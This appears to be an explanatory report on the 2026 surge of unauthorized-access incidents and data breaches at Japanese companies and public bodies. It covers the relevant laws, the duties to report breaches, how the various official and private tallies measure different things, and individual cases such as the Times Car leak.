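# The 2026 rise in unauthorized access to Japanese companies' systems and its link to AI misuse

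## What happened in 2026 and what counts as unauthorized access

In the autumn of 2026, dozens of Japanese companies and public bodies disclosed that intruders had entered their systems, and many warned that customers' data had leaked or might have. The announcements were most frequent between late September and November. By 12 October, the ruling party was describing "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called ministers to an emergency meeting on 26 October and told them that anxiety was growing over misuse of the leaked information, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*. On 6 November, her government announced an emergency package of 10 billion yen, about $63 million. She said that day that the era of AI-generated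 attacks made a rapid response essential, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). Japan also raised the matter with the G7, whose digital ministers met online on 20 October.

Politicians, security researchers and the press attribute part of the rise to attackers using AI. To assess that claim, readers need to know what a Japanese company is reporting when it announces "unauthorized access" (*fusei akusesu*). The term refers to a crime that is not the same as the data theft that worries the public.

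### The offense

The *Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access* (1999; English translation by Japanese Law Translation) defines unauthorized access in terms of what it calls an access control feature, a mechanism on a networked computer that checks a code and lifts restrictions only when the code matches one belonging to an authorized user. The code can be a password or can be generated from a fingerprint, a voice or a signature.

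Under Article 2, anyone who enters another person's code over a network to get past that check, such as a stolen password, commits unauthorized access. So does anyone who gets around the restriction by sending the computer other information or commands. This usually means exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. (A patch is an update that removes the flaw.) The Act also covers an intruder who gets around the restriction by attacking a separate machine that guards the target, such as a login server in front of a customer database.

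Unauthorized access is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. Lesser penalties apply to obtaining or storing someone's identification code for that purpose, supplying the code to others, and setting up a fake login page to trick its owner into entering it.

The offense is complete once the intruder gets in, so a prosecutor need not show that they copied or damaged anything. Using an AI model to find the flaw does not change the crime. The definition does not cover a person who reads a database that its owner left open to the internet, because they have bypassed no access control, or an employee who copies the customer list with their own valid password, because they have not used anyone else's. Both can still do a great deal of harm. The Act also exempts people who have the administrator's approval, which is why companies can hire testers to break into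 their systems.

### Breaches, ransomware and floods of traffic

A data breach is the loss, theft or exposure of data, and many breaches involve no intruder, so the number of breaches is a poor measure of the number of intrusions. Nara Prefecture's (奈良県) *個人データの漏えい等報告について*, a leaflet for businesses, gives the examples of a lost USB stick with hospital patients' records on it and a newsletter that a company sends to more than 1,000 members with every address in the CC line instead of BCC. In the year to March 2025, errors by pharmacies and hospitals in issuing and sending medical documents remained a leading source of reported breaches, ahead of unauthorized access, according to MLex's *Data breach notifications continue to rise in Japan, regulator says* (2025).

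Not every intrusion ends in a breach either. An intruder may take nothing, or the victim may be unable to tell what was taken. Companies that can't tell tend to announce an upper bound. On 6 October 2026, for example, the discount chain Mr. Max said that unauthorized access to its online shopping server may have compromised the data of up to 1.7 million customers (Xinhua, *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions*, 2026). Many of the large figures from that autumn similarly count potentially exposed records, which are database entries an intruder could have reached, rather than confirmed thefts. They are also not a reliable count of people, since one person can hold several accounts.

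Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Osaka Metropolitan University suspected a ransomware attack after about 500 servers stopped working on 2 October 2026. The university cancelled lectures and, Xinhua reported, warned that data on at least 130,000 students and teachers might have leaked. Outages and leaks often occur together because many ransomware groups copy files before encrypting them. They then name the victim on a leak site, a web page where they publish stolen data to force payment. Since the attacker normally has to break in first, a single ransomware case can be an unauthorized access, a data breach and a system failure, and it will be classified differently in different tallies.

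In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send so much traffic to a site or network device that ordinary users cannot reach it. The attacker does not gain access to the system. A DDoS attack on Japan Airlines on 26 December 2024 delayed flights, but the airline said no customer data had leaked.

### Who has to be told

Suppose an online shop finds on 1 October that someone has gained unauthorized access to the server that holds its customer list. The shop first has to stop the intrusion. Mr. Max, for example, halted its online services, blocked the route the attacker had used and called in outside specialists. The shop then has to go through several reporting processes with different deadlines.

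The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, comes first for most companies. Reporting to it used to be a matter of best efforts. It became a duty in 2022, and the commission set out the rules in its slides of that May, *個人情報保護法改正に伴う漏えい等報告の義務化と対応について* (個人情報保護委員会, 2022). A private business must report a leak, loss or damage of personal data, or a likely one, if any of these holds:

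- the data are sensitive, such as the results of employees' health checks;
- misuse could cause financial loss, as with credit card numbers;
- someone probably acted with a wrongful purpose;
- more than 1,000 people are affected.

The 1,000-person threshold matters mainly for accidents. The other conditions apply even if only one record is affected, and the commission gives unauthorized access as an example of a wrongful purpose. If the shop's intruder may have taken one customer's address, the shop has to report it. Ransomware can trigger the duty to report even if no data was taken because, according to the leaflet on Nara's site, personal data that an attacker has encrypted beyond recovery also counts. The threshold for public bodies is lower, at more than 100 people, according to a briefing by the city of Machida (町田市).

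The shop must send a first report "promptly", which the commission takes to mean within about three to five days of learning of the problem, with whatever it knows by then. A full report is due within 30 days, or 60 where a wrongful purpose is likely. The commission's guidance page, *漏えい等の対応とお役立ち資料* (個人情報保護委員会), still gave the same thresholds and the 60-day limit in April 2026. If a shop learned of an intrusion on 1 October, its full report would be due at the end of November. Much of what alarmed the public in October therefore came from investigations with weeks left to run, and first figures can rise or fall substantially.

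The commission can investigate, give guidance, issue recommendations and finally issue orders. A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. Parliament added a system of administrative fines on 10 July 2026, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines* reports that the same bill was to ease some notification rules. But the amended law is due to take effect by July 2028, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026), so the older rules applied throughout the autumn wave.

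The shop must also notify its customers. Baker McKenzie's *Security Requirements and Breach Notification* (2025) lists affected individuals, along with the regulator, among those a business must notify. According to the Machida briefing, a public body's notice must outline the event and state the kinds of data involved, the cause, and any further harm that has followed or may follow. If a company cannot reach everyone affected, the law lets it take other steps, such as a public announcement, which is one reason so many intrusions become known through statements on corporate websites.

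The 1999 Act does not oblige a victim to report the crime to the police, but Article 9 offers help to those who do. A victim can send records of how the system was running to the prefectural public safety commission, the board that oversees the local police. If the request is reasonable, the commission must provide advice, guidance and data to help prevent a repeat. Article 10 requires the National Public Safety Commission and two ministers to report publicly on the state of unauthorized access at least once a year. An arrest is less likely. The National Police Agency traced 99.4 percent of the attack-related traffic it observed in 2024 to internet addresses abroad, according to the government slides *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室, 2025). An address may show only the last machine the attacker passed through, so tracing it is only an early step in attribution, the work of establishing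 who carried out an attack and with what confidence.

If the shop's owner is a listed company, it must also decide whether investors need to know, which depends on whether the facts matter to an investment decision. In *サイバー対処能力強化法*, a guide for listed companies, the lawyer Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) warns that a report to the state does not automatically require a market disclosure. Management has to judge the effect on the business separately. The company may never disclose a small data theft to the exchange, but it will probably disclose a week without shipments, even if no personal data leaked.

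### The extra duty on infrastructure

A different set of rules took effect on 1 October 2026, in the middle of the wave. Parliament had passed the underlying law in May 2025 as part of the scheme known as active cyber defense. The rules apply to companies that the government has designated in 15 sectors, including electricity, railways, telecommunications and finance, so an ordinary retailer is not covered. There were 258 designated companies in July 2026, according to Watanabe, and their duty covers only the computers that affect essential services.

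These operators report to the minister for their sector and to the prime minister. The first report is due promptly and the detailed one within 30 days. Draft guidance from July 2026 defined "promptly" as three to five days for ransomware and other intrusions, and as soon as possible for DDoS attacks. Under the draft, the time limit runs from when the operator can reasonably judge that a reportable event has happened, not from an automatic alert. Operators must also report some failed attacks if they touched an important enough device, so these reports will include events that the privacy regulator never sees.

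It is hard to tell which systems the new duty covers when contractors run them. Daiwa Securities said on 5 October that an intruder had entered a server run by one of its contractors and that data on about 110,000 customers might have leaked. Watanabe lists Daiwa among the designated securities firms. Whether the duty covers a server like that one depends on whether the designated company uses it for the protected business and how it connects to the systems that matter, not on who owns it. If the contractor is slow to tell the designated company about an intrusion, the company's own report will also be late.

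Companies hit by cyberattacks had complained about the paperwork before the 2026 rise. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (渡邉, 越田, 2025) describe in *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* how companies reported the same attack to the privacy regulator, their ministry and the police while still responding to it. Common forms for DDoS and ransomware attacks have reduced this work since 1 October 2025, but deadlines and conditions still differ from law to law.

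### JPCERT/CC and the National Cybersecurity Office

Nearly every account of the 2026 attacks mentions two other bodies with easily confused names. JPCERT/CC, the Japan Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center, is independent of the government. Victims and researchers report incidents to it voluntarily. It contacts the operators of the machines involved, in Japan and abroad, and asks them to act, but it cannot compel or punish anyone. It also publishes warnings and quarterly incident counts, and helps software makers and the people who find flaws agree on when to make a vulnerability public.

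The government's National Cybersecurity Office opened on 1 July 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Opening Ceremony of the National Cybersecurity Office* (2025), and replaced a smaller center founded ten years earlier. At the same time, the prime minister took over from the chief cabinet secretary as head of the headquarters above that center, according to Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*. The office handles the infrastructure operators' reports on the prime minister's behalf. Under the strategy that the cabinet adopted in December 2025, the office is to gather and analyze all the information the government collects on attacks, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy*. It also issues warnings. On 9 October 2026, it sent the ministries instructions to pass on to local bodies and companies, according to Hürriyet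 Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*.

### Before 2026

Japan had serious intrusions before 2026. Ransomware shut down services at a large Osaka hospital in 2022 and halted work at the port of Nagoya in 2023. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), reviewing 2024, reported the privacy regulator's view that many unauthorized-access cases happened because businesses neglected security measures that should have been standard. Reports of personal data breaches of all kinds fell slightly to 19,417 in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026).

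Two ransomware attacks in the autumn of 2025 drew ordinary consumers' attention to the subject. On 29 September the brewer Asahi Group lost the use of its systems for taking orders and shipping goods in Japan, and staff went back to processing orders by hand. The Qilin group named Asahi on its leak site, and in November the company said the attack might have exposed the details of about 1.9 million people. On 19 October ransomware hit Askul, a mail-order supplier of office goods. Askul's logistics arm also served other retailers, so the stoppage interrupted Muji's online sales.

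That December the government's cyber chief, Yoichi Iida, said he would not be surprised to find "some hole or some mistake even by the major companies" (quoted in The Star, *Japan's cyber chief warns nation still behind on cybersecurity*, 2025). Two days after that article appeared, Askul reported that about 740,000 records had leaked and that the intruder had probably used an administrator account Askul had issued to a contractor. The account was protected only by a password.

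## How many intrusions there were, and what each figure measures

Businesses sent Japan's privacy regulator 2,094 reports of personal data breaches involving unauthorized access between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year (April 2025 to March 2026), according to Kyodo News figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). These counts are the most useful official measure of the rise, but they became public only in late October.

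Until then, journalists relied on private tallies, and three claims spread: that Japan had seen more incidents by early October than in all of 2025, that over 100 attacks had hit major sectors during the year, and that more than 68 million records had potentially been exposed in about two weeks. The first two almost certainly come from a single analyst's count.

### Where the press figures came from

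Ziegler (2026) made the comparison with 2025 on 9 October, in *Japans Wirtschaft kämpft mit einer wachsenden Zahl von Cyberangriffen*. Two days earlier, Yutaka Sejiyama, an analyst at the security company Macnica, had published a consistent count. *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (瀬治山, 2026) lists 119 cases by 6 October 2026, against 84 in 2025 and 62 in 2024. The other counts that support this comparison came out weeks later.

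The "over 100 attacks" figure is easier to trace. *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026) attributes the 119 to Macnica. The article gives the 2025 figure as 86, but Sejiyama's own text gives 84, and only 84 fits his total of 265 for the whole period.

Sejiyama counted publicly disclosed cases in which personal information leaked through a web system run by a Japanese organization, so "attacks on major sectors" is a poor description of his figure. The count excludes failed attacks and those that victims did not disclose. The systems involved include a library's catalogue search, seat reservations for a sightseeing train and bookings for a university's seminar house.

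He also left out several kinds of intrusion that he thought were the work of other attackers, including ransomware, phishing aimed at hotel booking systems, and attempts to log in to customers' accounts with passwords leaked from other services. He counted only cases he judged similar to the 2026 wave. The count is therefore useful for tracking one kind of intrusion, but a rise in it doesn't mean that intrusions of every kind increased.

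The 68 million figure comes from News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, published on 13 October. It is an unofficial count of records potentially exposed in incidents announced over "a little more than two weeks". The article doesn't name who compiled it.

A security news site reported a larger total for a longer period. Mimura (三村, 2026), in *国内の個人情報漏洩・漏洩の恐れ、2026年9〜10月の主要案件で延べ1億件相当超*, added up the main cases that organizations announced or updated between 1 September and 12 October and got more than 100 million leaked or possibly leaked personal records. That total includes maximum values and leaks that did not involve a cyberattack. The two tallies are compatible, since one period mostly contains the other, but they probably draw on many of the same corporate announcements, so neither does much to confirm the other.

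### What "more than all of 2025" implies

The comparison with 2025 sets a minimum for the size of the increase, even if neither year's total is known. For example, if a tally had N cases in 2025 and passed that total on 5 October 2026, the 278th day of the year, it averaged N/365 cases a day in 2025 and at least N/278 a day in 2026 up to that date. N cancels out when the second rate is divided by the first, leaving 365/278, or about 1.31, so the daily rate was at least 31 percent higher than in 2025.

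Macnica's tally passed the 2025 total before day 278, so the true increase is larger. Macnica counted 119 cases in 279 days, or 0.43 a day, up 85 percent from 0.23 a day in 2025.

All of the rise in this series came after June. Sejiyama says that 81 of the 119 cases became public from July onward, which leaves 38 for the first six months, or 0.21 a day, slightly below the 2025 average. From 1 July to 6 October the rate was 0.83 a day, about 3.6 times that average. Sejiyama writes that he began to feel around July that something was wrong.

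### The official series

The Personal Information Protection Commission's one-page *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* lists the number of reports by the month in which the commission received the first notice. The daily rates below are calculated from these monthly figures.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people | Reports with number of people unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
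| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

By the end of September, the commission had received 1,264 reports, eight more than in the whole previous fiscal year. The daily rate then rose fivefold in the first half of October.

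Xinhua calls these reports "incidents", but the commission warns that a contractor and its client may both have reported the same event. Financial and telecommunications companies generally report through their ministries, and the table omits those reports, along with reports from public bodies. All the figures are preliminary.

Police counts of ransomware cases rose much less. Mimura (三村, 2026), in *警察庁「令和8年警察白書」を全章横断 サイバー犯罪検挙1万5,108件で過去最多、ランサムウェアの被害226件*, cites the police white paper's total of 226 cases for 2025. The National Police Agency recorded 123 in the first half of 2026, the most in any half-year, according to Telecompaper's *Japan ransomware attacks hit record in first half of 2026*. The daily rate was about 10 percent above the 2025 average. The agency's series began only in the second half of 2020, according to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) in *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先*.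 About 60 percent of the victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which would be missing from a tally of well-known companies.

Macnica's separate count of ransomware attacks reached 239 for January to October 2026, compared with 228 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Ransomware attacks on Japanese companies more than double since 2021* (2026). The count includes attacks in which the intruders encrypted nothing. Another security company, S2W, reported a much steeper rise in Japanese ransomware damage in the first half of 2026, to about 1.6 times its previous level, according to TECH+'s *日本のランサムウェア被害が約1.6倍に、S2Wが2026年上半期の脅威動向を公開* (2026).

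Two official series labeled "unauthorized access" fell. In 2025 the police cleared 431 cases under the Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access, 132 fewer than in 2024, according to the communications ministry's (総務省) *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). A cleared case is one the police consider solved, so the series measures police results more than crime and leaves out intrusions by people abroad who are never identified.

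The other falling series counts break-ins to online brokerage accounts. Criminals hijacked thousands of accounts in the spring of 2025 and used many to trade shares. The Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026) records 5,484 cases of unauthorized access in April 2025 and 160 in June 2026. The first-half total fell from 13,314 in 2025 to 1,410 in 2026.

The table sets the series side by side. The last column compares average daily rates, because the periods differ in length.

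| Who counts | What one unit is | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy commission (official) | A business's report of a breach involving unauthorized access | 1,256, April 2025–March 2026 | 2,094, 1 April–16 October 2026 | +206% |
| Privacy commission (official) | A report of a breach from any cause, including from public bodies | 21,007, April 2024–March 2025 | 19,417, April 2025–March 2026 | −8% |
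| Police (official) | A ransomware case that a victim reported | 226, 2025 | 123, January–June 2026 | +10% |
| Police (official) | A cleared unauthorized-access case | 563, 2024 | 431, 2025 | −23% |
| Financial Services Agency (official) | Unauthorized access to an online brokerage account | 13,314, January–June 2025 | 1,410, January–June 2026 | −89% |
| Macnica (private) | A disclosed leak through a web system, with a shared contractor counted once | 84, 2025 | 119, 1 January–6 October 2026 | +85% |
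| Macnica (private) | A ransomware attack, with or without encryption | 228, 2025 | 239, January–October 2026 | +26% |

JPCERT/CC's quarterly totals of voluntary reports would add one more unit.

Some reports of "cyberattacks" use a far smaller unit than any of these. The communications ministry's white paper also includes data from NICTER, a network of sensors that records attack-related traffic on the internet. In 2025 the sensors picked up about 2.5 million packets for each address they watched, or one every 13 seconds. The total was 3 percent higher than in 2024. Most systems receive this kind of probing all the time, and the packet count is a poor measure of how many intruders get in.

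### Where the series disagree

Much of the disagreement between the figures comes from their different units. An intruder who copies a database of five million customers adds one to Macnica's count, while an intruder who logs in to five brokerage accounts may add five to the Financial Services Agency's count. In a combined total, a fall in unauthorized brokerage logins can easily outweigh a rise in database thefts, even though the thefts affect far more people.

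The rise is also hard to see in the commission's total for breaches of every kind, because accidents make up so much of that total that unauthorized access has little effect on the trend. Private-sector reports fell from 19,056 to 17,139 in the year to March 2026, while those from government bodies rose from 1,951 to a record 2,278, according to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. The 1,256 reports of unauthorized access were equal to only about 7 percent of the private-sector total, which would still have fallen if there had been twice as many.

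The series that cover 2026 also differ on how much ransomware contributed. The police and Macnica figures both show an increase in ransomware, but a modest one compared with the rise in leaks from web systems. The National Cybersecurity Office gave a similar account in a paper of 26 October. It said that leaks had increased greatly in 2026, that cases involving a million records or more had also increased, and that web-system cases had jumped in October. It described ransomware as continuing at a high level, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

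The start of the rise is harder to date. Macnica's web count stays flat until July, but the commission received 166 reports in April, well above the previous fiscal year's monthly average of about 105. Reports may have been climbing since the winter, which an annual total wouldn't show, or the extra spring reports may have come from kinds of intrusion that Sejiyama leaves out or from victims that made no public announcement.

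### Records and people

The commission puts the number of people in its 2,094 reports at about 260 million. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that the personal data of some 260 million individuals, "cumulatively more than twice Japan's population", leaked. Both the description of the figure as individuals and the claim that their data leaked need careful interpretation.

The commission's figure is a running total (*nobe*), which counts a person again each time they appear in another report. Since it is more than twice Japan's population, over half of the entries must be repeats or belong to people living abroad. Umebayashi (梅林, 2026) explains in *不正アクセスによる漏えい人数、半年余りでのべ2億6000万人に 日本人口の2倍超* that the figure covers leaks that businesses suspected as well as those they had confirmed.

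Six reports involved more than 10 million people each, so together they account for over 60 million of the 260 million. About 80 percent of the reports involved 100,000 people or fewer. In another 310, the business did not yet know the number, so the total may still rise even if investigators lower some of the early estimates.

The largest total in circulation comes from the policy committee of the Japanese Communist Party, an opposition party. The committee reviewed 447 cases announced since the start of 2026 and confirmed by 23 October. It counted about 330 million items of personal information that had leaked or might have, according to the party newspaper *Akahata*'s *個人情報漏えい３．３億件か* (2026). The total includes cases at hospitals, financial institutions and government offices. It counts some people more than once and combines figures that organizations calculated in different ways. The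 committee separately counted 1.61 million items connected with identity checks, which it regarded as especially serious.

The party found 447 announced cases, while the commission received 2,094 reports over a shorter period. The gap is partly due to contractors and clients reporting the same event, but it also suggests that many reported breaches never reached the press.

### One supplier with twelve clients

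The counts can differ widely if, for example, an intruder breaks once into the server of a company that runs online membership systems for twelve retailers.

Under Sejiyama's rule, this is one case. A newspaper that lists every retailer that posted an announcement on its own website would count twelve. The commission could receive thirteen reports, one from each retailer and one from the supplier.

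Suppose each retailer's member list has 100,000 entries, or 1.2 million in all. A customer with one account at each of three retailers and two at a fourth appears five times. If customers average three entries each, the 1.2 million entries belong to 400,000 people. If the supplier reports all 1.2 million entries and each retailer also reports its own 100,000, the total is 2.4 million, six times the number of people involved, even though each report counts its entries correctly.

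In a similar but larger case, IDC Frontier, a cloud subsidiary of SoftBank, reported a ransomware attack on 7 October, and the resulting outage hit 495 companies and local governments, according to Stanciuc. This could be a single attack in a ransomware tally and would not appear in Macnica's web count, but the commission could receive hundreds of reports about it, depending on how many clients kept personal data on the affected systems.

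### What can raise a count without more attacks

The legal duty to report dates from 2022 and applied throughout both periods, so it does not explain the rise in the commission's figures. The infrastructure operators' new duty, in force since 1 October, does not add to the commission's count.

Publicity is a more likely influence. A business reports an intrusion only after noticing it, and in early October businesses received several warnings to check for intrusions. The commission issued an alert about large-scale leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026), on 7 October. In an article that appeared the same day, Sejiyama advised organizations to check roughly the last month of their access logs. The National Cybersecurity Office issued its warning on 9 October. If a company checked its logs that week and found an intrusion from August, the commission's table would show it under October.

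Managers may also have become quicker to report a mere suspicion. The share of reports to the commission that did not say how many people were affected rose from 6 percent in August to 19 percent in September and 24 percent in the first half of October. Earlier reporting would produce this rise, but so would a large number of clients waiting for the same supplier to tell them what had happened.

Some of the intruders' methods, which Sejiyama describes as rough, overloaded systems or set off notifications to customers. He thinks this may be one reason so many organizations discovered and announced the intrusions. A quieter attacker could take the same data and not appear in any statistics for months.

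Disclosures also tend to cluster. Several organizations, including an insurer, a discount retailer and a university, announced possible leaks on 28 October, according to Xinhua. Intrusions disclosed on the same day may have taken place weeks apart.

Duplicate reports from IDC Frontier's clients could explain only part of October's jump. Even if all 495 affected clients had filed reports by 16 October and the commission's table included them all, subtracting them would leave 335 reports in 16 days, or 21 a day, twice the rate in September. The figure of 495 is certainly too high, because the table excludes local governments. Other suppliers' clients may also have filed duplicates, and the warnings may have led to the discovery of older intrusions, so the fivefold jump is not a reliable measure of how much faster the attackers were working.

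These problems affect the summer figures less. The commission received 212 reports in July and 235 in August, about twice the previous year's monthly average. Both months came before the October warnings and the attack on IDC Frontier. Sejiyama's count also rises from July, although he uses public announcements instead of confidential reports and counts a shared supplier only once.

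## The companies and agencies that reported breaches

The privacy commission publishes the number of breach reports but does not name the businesses that sent them, even for the six breaches reported in April that each affected more than a million people. The public therefore learns about individual cases from the businesses' own notices and the press, which give little information about the spring of 2026.

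In November 2025 the National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament, warned that an intruder in a system still under development might have obtained personal information, and it wrote to the people concerned. Almost four months later, on 11 March, the library's *Unauthorized Access to a System Under Development (Third Report)* (2026) announced that outside specialists had found no leak. If an investigation took as long at a company that announced a possible leak in October 2026, the company would not know whether data had leaked until February 2027.

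### July to November

On 10 July KDDI Web Communications, which rents out servers under the name CPI, told customers that some of their mail account information had leaked. The mail system belonged to the telecoms company KDDI, which had announced the intrusion four days earlier. According to KDDI Web Communications' (KDDIウェブコミュニケーションズ) *CPI メールサービスにおける不正アクセスのご報告* (2026), the intruder had exploited a vulnerability in another firm's software. A small business with a CPI mailbox therefore depended on the security of all three companies, though it had a contract only with KDDI Web Communications.

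The large cases began on 25 September with the car-sharing service Times Car, and others followed within days. By 4 October JOGMEC, a state agency that helps secure Japan's supplies of energy and metals, had announced that about 8,500 email addresses might have leaked. About 7,400 of them belonged to people outside the agency. In *金属鉱物資源機構（JOGMEC）に不正アクセス、約8,500件のメールアドレスが漏えいの恐れ*, Mimura (三村, 2026) warned of targeted phishing and pointed to the textile maker Toyobo, where one compromised account had led to the compromise of others.

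Daiwa Securities announced its contractor's breach on 5 October. Two days later, the ransomware attack on the cloud company IDC Frontier halted Nissui Logistics' logistics system at 17 sites and took Ibaraki Prefecture's websites offline, Stanciuc reported. Both were among the 495 clients whose systems went down because IDC Frontier's did.

On 9 October the telecoms company Enecom disclosed that an intruder had entered part of its internal network and appeared to have taken several files. It was still checking whether the files held customer information, and had found no leak of customer data from its internet service, Mega Egg, according to Mimura. By 12 October the railway company JR East had reported a leak of 1.67 million customer email addresses, and the convenience-store chain Lawson and the second-hand bookseller Bookoff had also reported leaks. News On Japan reported on 13 October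 that an intruder had entered the systems of a contractor that ran Yamaha Motor's online user community, and may have exposed data on about 1,600 members.

Public bodies were also breached. An intruder entered the systems of JETRO, the state trade-promotion organization, on 14 October, and JETRO closed its website three days later. On 19 October, JETRO did not yet know whether data had leaked or when the site would reopen, though its trade and investment advice service was still running, according to Mimura's *ジェトロ（JETRO）に不正アクセス、公式サイトを10月17日から公開停止* (2026).

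In the last ten days of October, GMO Internet Group was attacked and three announcements came from the energy sector. One concerned Dentori-net, a government site that *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) describes as an official website for electricity and gas trading information. Electricity and gas retailers use the site to file regular reports with their regulator, the Electricity and Gas Market Surveillance Commission, not to trade. An intruder entered it in the early hours of 27 October. The regulator announced the breach on 28 October, took the site offline and asked companies to file by email while it checked for a leak, Akinai reported. The records at risk were presumably companies' filings more than household accounts.

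Also on 28 October, an intrusion stopped Ecomegane, a service that solar panel owners use to monitor their output. Its operator, NTT Smile Energy, said on 13 November that the intruder had exploited a software vulnerability. It had found no sign that personal data had left the system. It expected to restore only part of the service in early December, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's (日本時事新聞) *太陽光監視「エコめがね」不正アクセス、原因はソフトの脆弱性 12月上旬に一部再開へ* (2026).

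The table compares ten cases. "Not stated" means that the named notices and press reports do not give the detail.

| Victim | Intrusion began | Found | Disclosed | Data within reach | Confirmed taken | Who claimed it | Service lost | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDI Web Communications (mail hosting) | Not stated | Not stated | 10 July | Mail account information | Some customers' mail account information | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
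| Times Car (car sharing) | Not stated | 25 September | 25 September | Up to about 6.6 million accounts | Details from 6,628,007 accounts; traces of 1,464,800 encrypted ID images leaving | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Daiwa Securities (brokerage) | Not stated | Not stated | 5 October | About 110,000 customers' data, on a contractor's server | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
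| IDC Frontier (cloud) | Not stated | Not stated | 7 October | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Systems of 495 companies and local governments | Not stated |
| JR East (railway) | Not stated | Not stated | By 12 October | Not stated | 1.67 million email addresses | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| JETRO (trade promotion) | 14 October | Not stated | By 19 October | Not stated | Still under investigation on 19 October | Not stated | Website, from 17 October | Not stated |
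| GMO Internet Group (cloud service for currency traders) | Not stated | 19–20 October | 21 October | All the service's servers, up to 27,000 | Customer information, total not stated; attackers posted what appeared to be one customer's data | Attackers demanding a ransom, name not stated | Whole service, from 21 October | No link to the AI tool Artex confirmed |
| ENEOS Power (electricity retailer) | 19 October | 27 October | 28 October | Not stated | 57 customers' data | Not stated | Some customer web pages, which the company blocked | Not stated |
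| Dentori-net (energy regulator's reporting site) | 27 October | Not stated | 28 October | Not stated | Still under investigation on 28 October | Not stated | Whole site | Not stated |
| NTT Smile Energy (solar monitoring) | 28 October | Not stated | Cause announced 13 November | Not stated | No trace of personal data leaving | Not stated | Whole service, partial restart due early December | Not stated |

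### Times Car

Park24, best known for its parking lots, owns Times Car. At 9:07 on the morning of 25 September, it detected an intruder in Times Car's web system, and it published a notice that day saying a leak was possible. At 7:25 the next morning, it finished blocking the intruder's route and confirmed that they could no longer get in. Park24's (パーク２４) second notice, *タイムズカーWebシステムへの不正アクセスに関する調査結果および今後の対応について（第2報）* (2026), published on 28 September, put the number of affected accounts at about 6.6 million. By then the company had confirmed that someone had obtained members' data, according to Akiyama's (秋山, 2026) blog post *タイムズカー660万件の個人情報流出*, which sets out the notice's timeline.

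The company finished blocking the intrusion about 22 hours after detecting it. *免許証画像が漏れると何が“ヤバい”のか タイムズカーで最大約660万件の個人情報漏えいで考えられる「3つのリスク」* (山口, 2026) reports that the theft happened within that period. If so, the intruder was still copying data after the company knew about the intrusion.

The stolen records included names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses and driver's license details. They also included passwords, which Park24 said it had stored in an irreversible form, and IDs linking members to nine outside services, including one run by the railway group JR West. The system held no credit card data. People were alarmed about the photographs of driver's licenses and other identity documents that customers had uploaded when they joined.

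Dates of birth and faces are harder to change than a stolen password, and a date of birth can't be changed at all. Yamaguchi's main worry was eKYC, the online identity check in which new customers photograph their face and license with a phone. Criminals with the stolen images might try to pass this check and open a bank account or take out a loan in the victim's name. By 11 October people were rushing to have their licenses reissued, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Driver's license data breaches becoming major concern in Japan* (2026). Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Financial Services Agency had told banks to accept only identity documents with a chip, such as passports and My Number cards.

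Many of those people had left Times Car years earlier, and others had never finished their applications. Park24 had kept former members' license images for seven years and, when asked why, cited its duty under corporate tax law to keep transaction records. Okada (岡田, 2026), in *タイムズカー、退会者の免許証画像も「7年」保存していた理由 パーク24に聞いた*, found no basis in that law for keeping the images. Akiyama found that the transport ministry's rules require rental car companies to write the license number in their rental ledger and keep it for at least two years, but do not require a picture.

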